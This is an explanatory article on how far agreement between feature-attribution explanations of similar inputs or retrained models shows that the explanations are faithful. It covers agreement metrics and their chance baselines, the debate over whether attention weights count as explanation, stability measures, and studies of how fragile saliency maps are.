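# Agreement between explanations of similar inputs and of models trained on the same task, and what it establishes

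## What does it mean for two explanations to agree?

Researchers often judge explanations of a machine-learning model's decisions by checking whether they agree. They make a change that should leave the model's reasons much the same, such as altering one word of a text or training the same kind of model again from a different random start, and see whether the explanation changes. Explanations that change little look more trustworthy, but how much more is disputed, partly because people use "agree" loosely to cover several different comparisons and many ways of scoring them.

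### Classifiers and feature attributions

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort film reviews into positive and negative, chest X-rays into healthy and diseased, or loan applicants into good and bad risks. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. A neural network may have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model classified a particular applicant as a bad risk.

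Most work on agreement concerns feature attributions, which give each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a score for its contribution to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write an attribution as φ(f, x), a list of d numbers for a model f and an input x with d features. A positive score usually means that the feature pushed the prediction towards the category being explained, and a negative score that it pushed the prediction away, though some methods give only the size of the contribution. The main methods calculate these scores in different ways.

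- The gradient method computes how fast the model's output would change if one nudged each feature slightly.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times over and averages the gradients.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, a quantity from game theory: the average change in the prediction when a feature joins a set of other features.
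- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's predictions on them, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one whose coefficients serve as the scores.
- Occlusion covers or deletes one part of the input at a time and measures how far the prediction moves.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and passes its value back through the network, layer by layer, under a rule that keeps the total roughly constant.

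Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. To measure what a feature contributes, a method generally needs something to represent the input without that feature, and there are many candidates, such as zero, the average value in the data, or a blurred version of the image.

SHAP and LIME also involve chance, so running either method twice on the same model and input can give two different attributions. For a model with d features, computing one feature's exact Shapley value requires evaluating 2^(d−1) subsets of the other features, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. With 20 features that is more than half a million subsets, so the general-purpose versions of SHAP use a sample. LIME generates new randomly altered copies of the input each time it runs.

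### Why check agreement at all?

Researchers usually cannot test an explanation by comparing it with the model's actual reasons, because they don't know those reasons. They can build toy models whose workings they know, but, as Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the true importance of each feature is typically unavailable in the settings where people want explanations. Human judges cannot supply it either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, anyone who understood the model well enough to assess the explanation would not have needed it.

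People can judge whether an explanation is convincing, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. They insist on distinguishing this from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) describes a case that shows how much the two can differ. Certain models for diagnosing pneumonia had learned to rely on a metal token that radiologists place in the X-ray, because the token revealed the hospital and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. A faithful heat map for such a model would highlight the token and strike a doctor as nonsense, while a heat map highlighting the lungs would look right but misrepresent how the model made its prediction.

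A person who sees an odd heat map therefore cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model has failed, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. An explanation's usefulness does not show that it reflects the model's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of wrong predictions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

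Researchers can measure agreement without human judgement or a known correct explanation. They need only two explanations and a way of comparing them, and a computer can do the comparison thousands of times. But this approach assumes that similar reasoning should produce similar explanations, and that assumption needs its own defence.

### One model on similar inputs, several models on one input

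The definitions of the two main comparisons, stability and consistency, come from *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models* (Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, 2018). Christoph Molnar restates them in *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. Stability is the similarity of a fixed model's explanations for similar inputs. A test of stability compares E(f, x), the explanation of model f on input x, with E(f, x′), where x′ is a slightly altered x. Consistency is the similarity of explanations between models that have learned the same task and make similar predictions. A test of consistency compares E(f, x) with E(g, x), where g is another such model.

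Both definitions require the predictions to be similar. Stability doesn't apply when a small edit flips the model's answer, because the explanation may then properly change too. Molnar considers stability always desirable, but he is warier of consistency because two models can make similar predictions from different features, and a good explanation method should then show the difference.

The simplest way to get several models for one task is to change the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. For *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 models, varying three of these choices one at a time or all together: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

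Models from such a pool with nearly the same accuracy belong to a Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The set contains every model f of a given kind whose error L(f) is at most L* + ε, where L* is the lowest error any model of that kind achieves and ε is a small tolerance. If the best model is right 95% of the time and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model of that kind that is right at least 94% of the time. Nobody can list the full set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues work with the members they found in their own pools.

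Two models can each be right 94% of the time but make errors on different inputs, and comparing explanations of different predictions would not be very informative. Apicella and colleagues therefore compare attributions only where two models predict the same class. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) do the same in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, where they trained pairs of text classifiers that differ only in the random starting weights of their final layers. Two models that give the same predictions on every input tested are equivalent on that data, but they may differ on other inputs or use different features to reach the same predictions.

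A third comparison is between different explanation methods applied to a single model, and *The Disagreement Problem* is the standard study of it. But *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) rightly treats the choice between methods as a separate question from whether equivalent models get the same explanation.

### The same words for different tests

Readers of this literature have to check what each author means by "consistency". Watson and colleagues mean agreement between retrained models, which is close to the 2018 definition. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) also uses the word for agreement between models, and uses "continuity" for agreement between similar inputs. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of language models that read financial text, first uses "consistency" for whether altering the input changes the explanation,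 which is stability. It then measures a different property, how steady feature rankings are over repeated calls to a model whose answers vary. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) uses "stability" for agreement under added noise and "consistency" for agreement between repeated runs of a random explanation method on one unchanged input. The online catalogue of metrics kept by the German research centre DFKI has separate entries for comparison across models and for repeated runs on the same model and input.

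"Stability" and "robustness" are also used inconsistently. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, found "stability" used to mean sensitivity to the settings of the explanation method. They use "robustness" to cover changes to the input, the model and those settings. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, restrict "robustness" to changes in the input, and observe that what one author calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg list "robustness" among the names that authors have given to faithfulness. *EXCODER* (2026), on explaining time-series classifiers, classifies agreement across training runs as "implementation invariance".

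"Consistency" can refer to either kind of agreement, so an author can report high consistency without training a second model. Calling agreement between models "cross-model consistency" avoids that ambiguity and leaves "stability" for agreement between one model's explanations of similar inputs.

### Scoring agreement

Suppose two classifiers both judge the sentence "A slow film saved by truly superb acting" to be positive, and one explanation method gives the following scores. The scores are invented and are absolute values.

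| Word | Score, model 1 | Rank | Score, model 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| acting | 0.16 | 2 | 0.15 | 3 |
| saved | 0.15 | 3 | 0.16 | 2 |
| truly | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |
| slow | 0.08 | 5 | 0.08 | 5 |
| film | 0.05 | 6 | 0.05 | 6 |
| by | 0.04 | 7 | 0.04 | 7 |
| a | 0.02 | 8 | 0.02 | 8 |

The two attributions are identical except that "acting" and "saved" have changed places. Most people would call that near-perfect agreement, but whether it gets a high score depends on the measure.

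Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scored features that the two attributions have in common. With k = 2, model 1's list is "superb, acting" and model 2's is "superb, saved". They share one of the two words, so the overlap is 0.5. With k = 1 or k = 3 it would be 1.0, but k = 2 happens to cut between two words whose scores differ by 0.01.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Here one word is on both lists and three words ("superb", "acting", "saved") are on at least one, which gives 1/3, or 0.33. Zafar and colleagues use it on the top 25% of words and write it Jaccard@25%. For lists of equal length, it carries the same information as top-k overlap but gives lower scores when the lists overlap only partly. If the overlap is o, the Jaccard score is o/(2 − o), so a Jaccard score of 0.5 means that the lists share two thirds of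 their members.

Rank correlation uses the whole ordering. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) for n features without ties, where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. If two of eight words each move by one place, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/504, or about 0.98. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves. It treats each list of scores as a vector, multiplies the two scores for each feature, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. For the table above, the result is more than 0.999. If model 2 had instead given "saved" 0.35 and "acting" 0.11, the ranks and every agreement measure based on them would not change, but the cosine similarity would fall to 0.93.

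So one pair of explanations can score 0.33, 0.5, 0.98 or 0.999, and all of these scores are correct because they come from measures that suit different uses. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who work with attributions; 21 of them called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Such readers can ignore changes near the bottom of the list but not a change in a top entry. A correlation over all the features can miss that change because it also counts hundreds of words that barely matter. Distances between raw scores can miss it too, as Hwang and colleagues found with SHAP. Their remedy includes rank-biased overlap, which compares the two lists at every depth and gives more weight to the top ranks.

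Top-k lists generally rank features by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. Two lists can therefore overlap perfectly even if a past bankruptcy ranks first in both but counts against granting a loan in one and in favor of it in the other. Krishna and colleagues add a stricter score, sign agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both explanations.

A single pixel in an image means little, so Krishna and colleagues apply those scores to larger patches instead of listing the top-k pixels. Another option is structural similarity, which engineers devised to judge image quality. It slides a small window over both heat maps, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark inside the window, and averages the results over all positions. Identical maps score 1. Blank areas also count, and windows where both maps are close to zero match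 almost perfectly, so two sparse maps that highlight different spots can still get a high score.

Watson and colleagues reject cosine similarity for comparing retrained models, arguing that it misses small but important changes. They train a simple classifier to predict which of two models an attribution came from. If it is right half the time, it can't distinguish the attributions and consistency is 1. If it is right 97.5% of the time, consistency is 0.05. None of the other scores measure whether attributions reveal which model produced them. This score can be very strict. If model 2 had always scored "superb" slightly lower than model 1 did, the classifier could have told the models apart even if every ranking matched.

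### What chance gives

An agreement score means little unless we know what score unrelated explanations would get. If two rankings of many features are random, each feature in the top quarter of one has a one-in-four chance of being in the top quarter of the other, so the expected overlap is 0.25. With 100 features, the two lists of 25 share about 6 on average and cover about 44 between them, so the Jaccard score is about 0.14. Spearman's correlation between random rankings averages zero. For cosine similarity, the chance level depends on how the scores are distributed. It averages about zero when random scores are as often negative as positive, but about 0.75 when they are all positive and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.8 between two maps of positive scores may therefore be barely above chance.

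In the eight-word sentence, the top quarter is two words. Two random rankings share at least one of their top two words 46% of the time, so an overlap of 0.5 on one such sentence is not evidence that the explanations agree. By contrast, a Spearman correlation of 0.98 or better occurs by chance once in 5,040 pairs of rankings. Researchers who use top-k overlap on short texts have to average over many texts.

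*Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) warns that Jaccard similarity rises artificially as k approaches the total number of features. *The Disagreement Problem* compares the top five features in one of its datasets, on criminal defendants, which has only seven features. Random rankings would overlap by 0.71 on average there, and no two rankings could overlap by less than 0.6, since two lists of five drawn from seven must share at least three.

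The size of the units matters for a similar reason. In *More Than Words* (2021), one comparison of two equivalent text classifiers gave the same top-ranked quarter of features in 53% of cases when the features were sentences, and never when they were tokens (words or pieces of words). Sentences may well be steadier units, but part of this gap arises because a text has fewer sentences than tokens. A text of eight sentences has only two in its top quarter, and random rankings will pick the same two once in 28 tries. A text of 200 tokens has fifty in its top quarter, and a single substitution prevents a perfect match.

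Random rankings are also too easy a standard in many cases, because real explanations follow patterns that random ones lack. *AtomEx* (2026) compares the image regions that models from three seeds mark as evidence for a class, and reports a Jaccard score over pixels of 0.55 for beagles and 0.75 for school buses. It sets a better chance level by pairing one seed's region with another seed's region on a different picture, which gives 0.16 and 0.17. Photographers tend to put the dog near the middle, and a comparison with scattered random pixels would have counted the resulting overlap as agreement between the models. Hwang and colleagues instead build a reference scale by shuffling a common ranking by known amounts and recording how much disagreement each amount produces.

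The top of the scale also needs checking, because a random explanation method may not score 1 even when the experiment is repeated exactly. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that refuses a woman a loan. One run of SHAP ranks the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan highest. A second run, on the same model and applicant, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. The top-3 overlap is zero, which would happen about half the time with two random rankings of the dataset's 16 features. The example was chosen to make the point, but someone comparing models trained with two different seeds, using one SHAP run for each, could blame the models for a difference that came from SHAP's sampling. Hwang and colleagues therefore measure the two effects separately, first changing the sampled data with the model fixed and then changing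 the model's seed with the explainer's settings fixed.

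## Should faithful explanations agree at all?

Agreement is a useful test of faithfulness only if faithful explanations should agree. The usual argument is that if two models reason in the same way, or one model reasons in the same way about two inputs, explanations that reflect the reasoning should match. Researchers therefore conclude that when predictions match but explanations differ, the explanations must be unfaithful. But they can observe only the predictions, so they have to assume that matching predictions come from matching reasoning, and this assumption is the argument's main weakness.

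### The two assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg looked at how researchers were evaluating faithfulness and wrote down what the evaluations took for granted. Two of the assumptions they found concern agreement:

- The model assumption: two models predict alike if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model decides alike if and only if its reasoning is alike.

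Under the model assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions. Under the prediction assumption, it is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg report these as the working definitions of their field, without endorsing them, and leave the question of their validity to later work.

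The model assumption is an "if and only if" statement, so it combines two claims. The first is that models with the same reasoning make the same predictions. This is fairly safe, since models that perform the same steps on the same input will get the same output. It also provides a way to test explanations that are themselves small models, such as a short decision tree built to imitate a neural network. If the tree and the network make different predictions for the same input, the tree cannot be an accurate account of the network.

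*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies the same half to pairs of models, and counts an explanation as inconsistent if it accompanies contradictory predictions from two models trained on the same task. That is a fair requirement for a complete explanation, but feature attributions leave a lot out. Suppose two models read "that guitar solo was sick" and both rely entirely on the last word, but only one has learned the slang. They make opposite predictions, yet an attribution that gives only the size of each word's contribution could be identical for both and faithful to both. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) gives the general reason, which is that knowing which inputs were relevant does not tell us what operations the model performed on them.

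### Same answer, different reasons

Tests of agreement between models depend on the second half of the model assumption, that models with the same predictions have the same reasoning, which is not always true. For example, one pneumonia classifier might rely on the metal token in the X-ray and another on the lungs. Both predict pneumonia on images that contain both the token and diseased lungs. A faithful method would produce a different heat map for each model and fail the test, while a method that highlighted the lungs both times would pass despite misdescribing the first model. When models reach the same answer for different reasons, high agreement is evidence against the explanation method.

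Testing these two classifiers on an X-ray with a token and healthy lungs would separate them. But two models can agree on every possible input and still work differently, just as two computer programs can sort any list correctly by different procedures. Researchers have found neural networks that learned different algorithms for the same task. SHAP, LIME and occlusion use only a model's outputs, so apart from sampling noise they must give the same attributions for two models that agree on every input. Those attributions may be right about which features matter, but they cannot show that the procedures differ. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the related point that, for models in science, agreement in behaviour "fixes nothing about agreement in structure".

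Researchers still make the inference, sometimes in a weaker form. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compared ten models trained with explanations as guidance and found that they gave very consistent predictions on test data, "implying they most probably use the same reasons". The qualification "most probably" is needed because high accuracy alone produces a lot of agreement. Two models that are each right 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of inputs, whatever features they use.

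This is the argument against valuing cross-model consistency for its own sake, and it is why Molnar is wary of it in *Properties of Explanations*. Dembinsky and colleagues leave it out of their seven desirable properties. Their list does include "consistency", but they mean only that repeated runs on the same model and input should give the same result. They reject the assumption that different models should all follow the same reasoning, citing 2020 work by Anders and colleagues that showed two models with the same predictions can have radically different inner workings.

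Their review keeps part of the idea under a separate property, continuity, which includes a metric for whether small changes to a model's weights can alter the explanation while barely affecting the predictions. The review treats such a change as a weakness of the explanation method, although the new weights may have changed the model's reasoning too. But it is right to leave out cross-model consistency, because a faithful method should sometimes lack it, so it should not be maximised. Agreement between models may still be informative when there is separate evidence that they reason alike, and some newer tests aim to provide that evidence.

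### Similar inputs, different paths

The prediction assumption can fail even though it concerns only one model. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives a simple counterexample, in which a decision tree first splits on an input's second feature, sending values below 3 down one branch and values above 3 down the other. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, take different branches, and the tree may then use entirely different features for each.

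A decision tree can send two similar inputs down different branches and still give the same answer. Suppose a tree that judges loan applications splits on a feature at 3, with the left branch checking savings and the right branch checking employment history. An applicant who does well on both gets the loan whether the feature is 2.99 or 3.01, but a correct explanation would cite savings at 2.99 and employment history at 3.01. A test that expects similar explanations when inputs and outputs are similar would therefore call a perfectly accurate method unfaithful.

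The other half of the assumption, that similar reasoning leads to similar decisions, can also fail. A model might add up points for each applicant and approve everyone who scores at least 0.5. Applicants with 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions by almost identical reasoning, so their explanations should be almost identical too. The assumption holds up better here if "decision" means the score rather than the final yes or no.

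Decision trees jump by design, whereas a neural network's output often changes gradually, so the loan example does not show that such jumps are common in the models people most want explained. It does refute Molnar's view that stability is always desirable, because the prediction stays the same. Zhou and colleagues instead value stability because they think people find slowly varying explanations easier to understand, whether or not the explanations are correct.

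Explanations can also be unstable because of the model. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) hypothesizes that similar inputs should get highly similar explanations, and proposes a metric for this similarity. It treats low scores as a sign that the model relies too heavily on certain features or reasons differently about similar cases. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's corollary, the same scores would indicate a problem with the explanation method, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

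### The dispute over attention weights

A 2019 dispute about attention, a component of many text classifiers, shows how much depends on these assumptions. In the models at issue, a recurrent network reads the text and produces a hidden state for each word, which is a list of numbers that also carries information about the surrounding words. The attention component gives each hidden state a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The prediction depends on the weighted average Σαₜhₜ, where hₜ is the hidden state of word t and αₜ is its attention weight. Many researchers displayed the weights as a heat map and read it as an explanation.

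Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should change it. For one text at a time, they replaced a trained model's attention weights and kept the hidden states and all other parameters fixed. In one experiment they shuffled the weights at random. In another they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

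They often succeeded. In one negative film review, the original attention weights highlighted the word "waste". The replacement weights highlighted "was", and the model's output was still 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights for that review typically moved the output by only 0.006. Exceptions included hospital records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few telling words determined the prediction and moving attention away from those words changed it.

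Jacovi and Goldberg place this argument under the prediction assumption because it compares different explanations of similar decisions on a single input. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no model had produced the alternative weights. The component that computes attention is trained together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace had separated the two. They had also left themselves a great deal of freedom in choosing the weights. In a two-class model, the final layer in effect turns each hidden state into one number and averages those numbers using the attention weights. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so countless different sets of weights would give the same average.

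Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole new models with the same architecture and training texts as the original, rewarding each for matching the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. This is a test under the model assumption, because it compares two complete models that predict alike. They also trained copies with no reward for changing attention. The table gives the average distance between each copy's attention and the original's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69. Of the copies rewarded for moving their attention, it shows the most accurate ones whose distance exceeded 0.4.

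| Dataset | Attention distance, copy not pushed | Attention distance, copy pushed apart | Output difference, copy pushed apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes records | 0.098 | 0.409 | 0.015 |
| Anaemia records | 0.056 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.075 | 0.514 | 0.036 |
| Full film reviews | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.014 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention. But copies trained only to match the predictions ended up with similar attention. The large differences appeared when models were trained to produce them, and even then they were usually harder to obtain than experiments that replaced attention weights one text at a time had suggested.

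Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the original model with eight seeds to see how much attention varies anyway. It already varied a lot on records in the diabetes dataset without the diagnosis, which makes the divergence Jain and Wallace found there less striking. They also forced some models to weight all words equally. On two news datasets, these models did almost as well as models with learned attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, reasoning that attention a model doesn't need cannot explain much.

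They then used attention weights from the original models and from strongly pushed copies to guide a simpler classifier that sees each word without its context. On full film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905. The pushed weights gave 0.700, below the 0.863 from weighting all words equally. The anaemia records were an exception, where the original and pushed weights showed no real difference. The result suggests that ordinary attention picks out informative words. It does not establish whether attention describes how the original model used them, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different classifier.

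The pushed copies don't settle the question of faithfulness either. If a copy combines its hidden states differently from the original, its attention map should differ too, and each map may be faithful to its own model. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, nobody can tell whether a very different attention map is a trick or a legitimate alternative. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Such models may be rarer for those tasks, or the method may only have failed to find them.

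A narrower version of Jain and Wallace's result still holds. Their replacement weights show that a prediction often does not depend on the particular attention weights, so it is wrong to say that the model classified the review as negative *because* it attended to "waste". They do not show that the model could equally well have attended to "was", and Jain and Wallace themselves note that their weights might be unlikely under the model's attention component. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that anyone hoping to find the one true explanation in attention should take the existence of alternatives seriously.

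### Why disproof is easier than proof

If the assumptions hold, a single pair of diverging explanations shows that a method is not always faithful. Proving faithfulness this way would require checking every input and, under the model assumption, every model that makes the same predictions. One of Jain and Wallace's datasets has sentences averaging 19 words and a vocabulary of 16,175, which allows about 10⁸⁰ 19-word strings.

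Even a complete check of agreement would not establish that a method is faithful. A method that always highlights the first word of a text would agree with itself everywhere and explain nothing. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with a method that names the same concept for every input. Agreement is at most a necessary condition of faithfulness, and the examples above show that it is necessary only where the reasoning is the same. So when two equivalent models get different explanations, either the method is unfaithful or the models reason differently, and we can't tell which from the comparison.

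Jacovi and Goldberg also object that disproofs are too easy to find. An explanation replaces a computation over perhaps millions of weights with a short list of scores, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. If one such case makes a method unfaithful, researchers will reject every method they examine and never learn which ones are good enough to use.

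They therefore ask for a graded notion of faithfulness and suggest two ways to develop one. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks but not others, such as for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. Or it might be faithful enough in some regions of the input space, so that people could rely on it there even if it fails elsewhere. They leave the exact definition to the field.

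*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on a technique that describes a model's internal states in words, proposes giving a description credit in proportion to how many correct predictions it yields about what the model would do under altered conditions. But researchers have no agreed scale for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it "an open validation problem" because the proxies used to measure it rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

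## How stable are explanations across similar inputs?

Stability tests need only one model, and researchers began running them on feature attributions in 2017 and 2018. The attributions did poorly. An imperceptible change to an image could move the highlighted region without changing the prediction. Much of the later work is about where this instability comes from, and the answer depends partly on how researchers measure it.

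### Measuring the change

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the measure that most later ones modify. Take an input x and consider every x′ within a small distance ε of it. For each x′, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and keep the largest result:

L(x) = max ‖E(f, x) − E(f, x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A function is Lipschitz continuous if this ratio never exceeds some fixed limit, so L(x) is a local Lipschitz estimate. If L(x) is 5, the explanation moves five times as far as the input somewhere near x.

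Nobody can try every x′, and each one tried requires a new explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a search procedure that chooses each new x′ based on the earlier results. They stopped it after 200 explanations, or after 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They also say that no single value of L is ideal. According to *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a very small L can also be a fault, because the explanation then hardly responds to the input.

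Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation for any x′ within a distance r of x:

S(x) = max ‖E(f, x′) − E(f, x)‖

If the Lipschitz ratio is at most L within that distance, S is at most r × L. Max-sensitivity is easier to estimate by random sampling, and it is always finite if the scores are bounded, while L can still be infinite. But, as Yeh and colleagues point out, an explanation that gives every input the same scores gets the best possible max-sensitivity. It also gets the best possible Lipschitz estimate.

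### Two correct answers about one function

A function of two variables shows how far apart correct explanations can be on these measures. Let f(x₁, x₂) be the larger of x₁ and x₂. The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are about 0.014 apart, and f equals 1.00 at both.

| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Size of change | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.414 | 100 |
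| Shapley values, zero baseline | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 | 1 |

The gradient is (1, 0) at the first input because nudging x₁ changes the output and nudging x₂ does not. At the second input the roles are reversed. For the Shapley values, an absent feature is set to zero. Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1.00, and adding it after x₂ raises the output from 0.99 to 1.00. These increases of 1.00 and 0.01 average 0.505, the Shapley value of x₁. For x₂, the increases are 0.99 and 0, which average 0.495.

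Both explanations are correct. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and that effect does switch from one feature to the other. The Shapley values describe how much each feature contributes compared with having neither, which is nearly equal in both cases. Someone who wanted to lower the output slightly would need the gradient, because the Shapley values don't show that only one of the features currently matters for that purpose. But the gradient alone doesn't show that the other feature is about to become the one that matters.

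Moving the inputs closer together, to (1.000, 0.999) and (0.999, 1.000), raises the gradient's ratio to 1,000, and moving them even closer raises it without limit. The gradient's max-sensitivity stays at 1.414. Many neural networks contain thousands of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output the larger of zero and their input. The gradients of these networks jump in the same way, so the Lipschitz measure can be infinite for gradient explanations of ordinary networks.

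### Dividing by what the model did

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the earlier measures are based only on the distance between inputs, which assumes that the model treats nearby inputs alike. They trained a small network on a toy two-class dataset and examined points near a given test point. The network put all of these points in the same class, but for some of them its internal values were closer to its values for the other class. They argue that a measure should not count differing explanations of such points as a fault.

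Their three relative stability scores have the same numerator, the size of the percentage change in the explanation, (E(f, x) − E(f, x′)) / E(f, x), worked out feature by feature. Each score takes the largest ratio over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and they differ in the denominator:

- Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input.
- Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the model's internal values, such as the outputs of a hidden layer.
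- Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw class scores.

Higher values mean less stable explanations, despite the names. The percentages matter because methods score features on different scales. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would multiply its Lipschitz ratio by ten but would not change the relative scores.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods, with random scores as a control, on data about credit risks, criminal defendants and incomes. For each dataset, they took 100 test inputs and made 50 slightly altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output versions of the stability measure, by 12.7% on average, as expected of a method that averages over nearby inputs.

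The function max(x₁, x₂) shows both the purpose of these scores and a problem with them. For positive inputs, a network can compute it as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Between the two inputs in the table, the ReLU unit's value falls from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%. Relative representation stability divides by the change in representation, so the explanation could change a great deal and still score well. The output does not change at all, so relative output stability would divide by zero if Agarwal and colleagues had not set a minimum for the denominator. With that minimum, even the small and correct shift in the Shapley values could get a very bad score, depending on the minimum chosen. Dividing by the change in output penalises any explanation that gives different reasons for equal outputs. The gradient's percentage change is undefined here because one of its attribution scores is zero.

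### The first experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on random forests (collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined) trained on standard tabular datasets. They then compared a wider range of methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Adding faint noise to a digit barely changed the predicted probability but considerably altered the explanations, especially those from LIME and occlusion. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, they found an almost invisible change that moved the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map. They concluded that most methods were not robust, and that LIME and SHAP were less robust than the gradient-based methods.

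The mastiff example shows that such inputs exist, but a worst-case search cannot show how often a user would meet one. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested both random changes and deliberate attacks. They took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and explained each with gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation. The random test raised or lowered every pixel at random by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacks adjusted the pixels over 300 rounds to change the explanation as much as possible within the same limit, while keeping the predicted class fixed.

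On average, random noise alone left less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in the top 1,000 for all three methods. The photographs have roughly 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their top 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so the pixel count overstates the visible change. The attacks changed the maps far more. In a photograph of a lorry, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it while the network still recognised the lorry. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, but attacks on it also succeeded.

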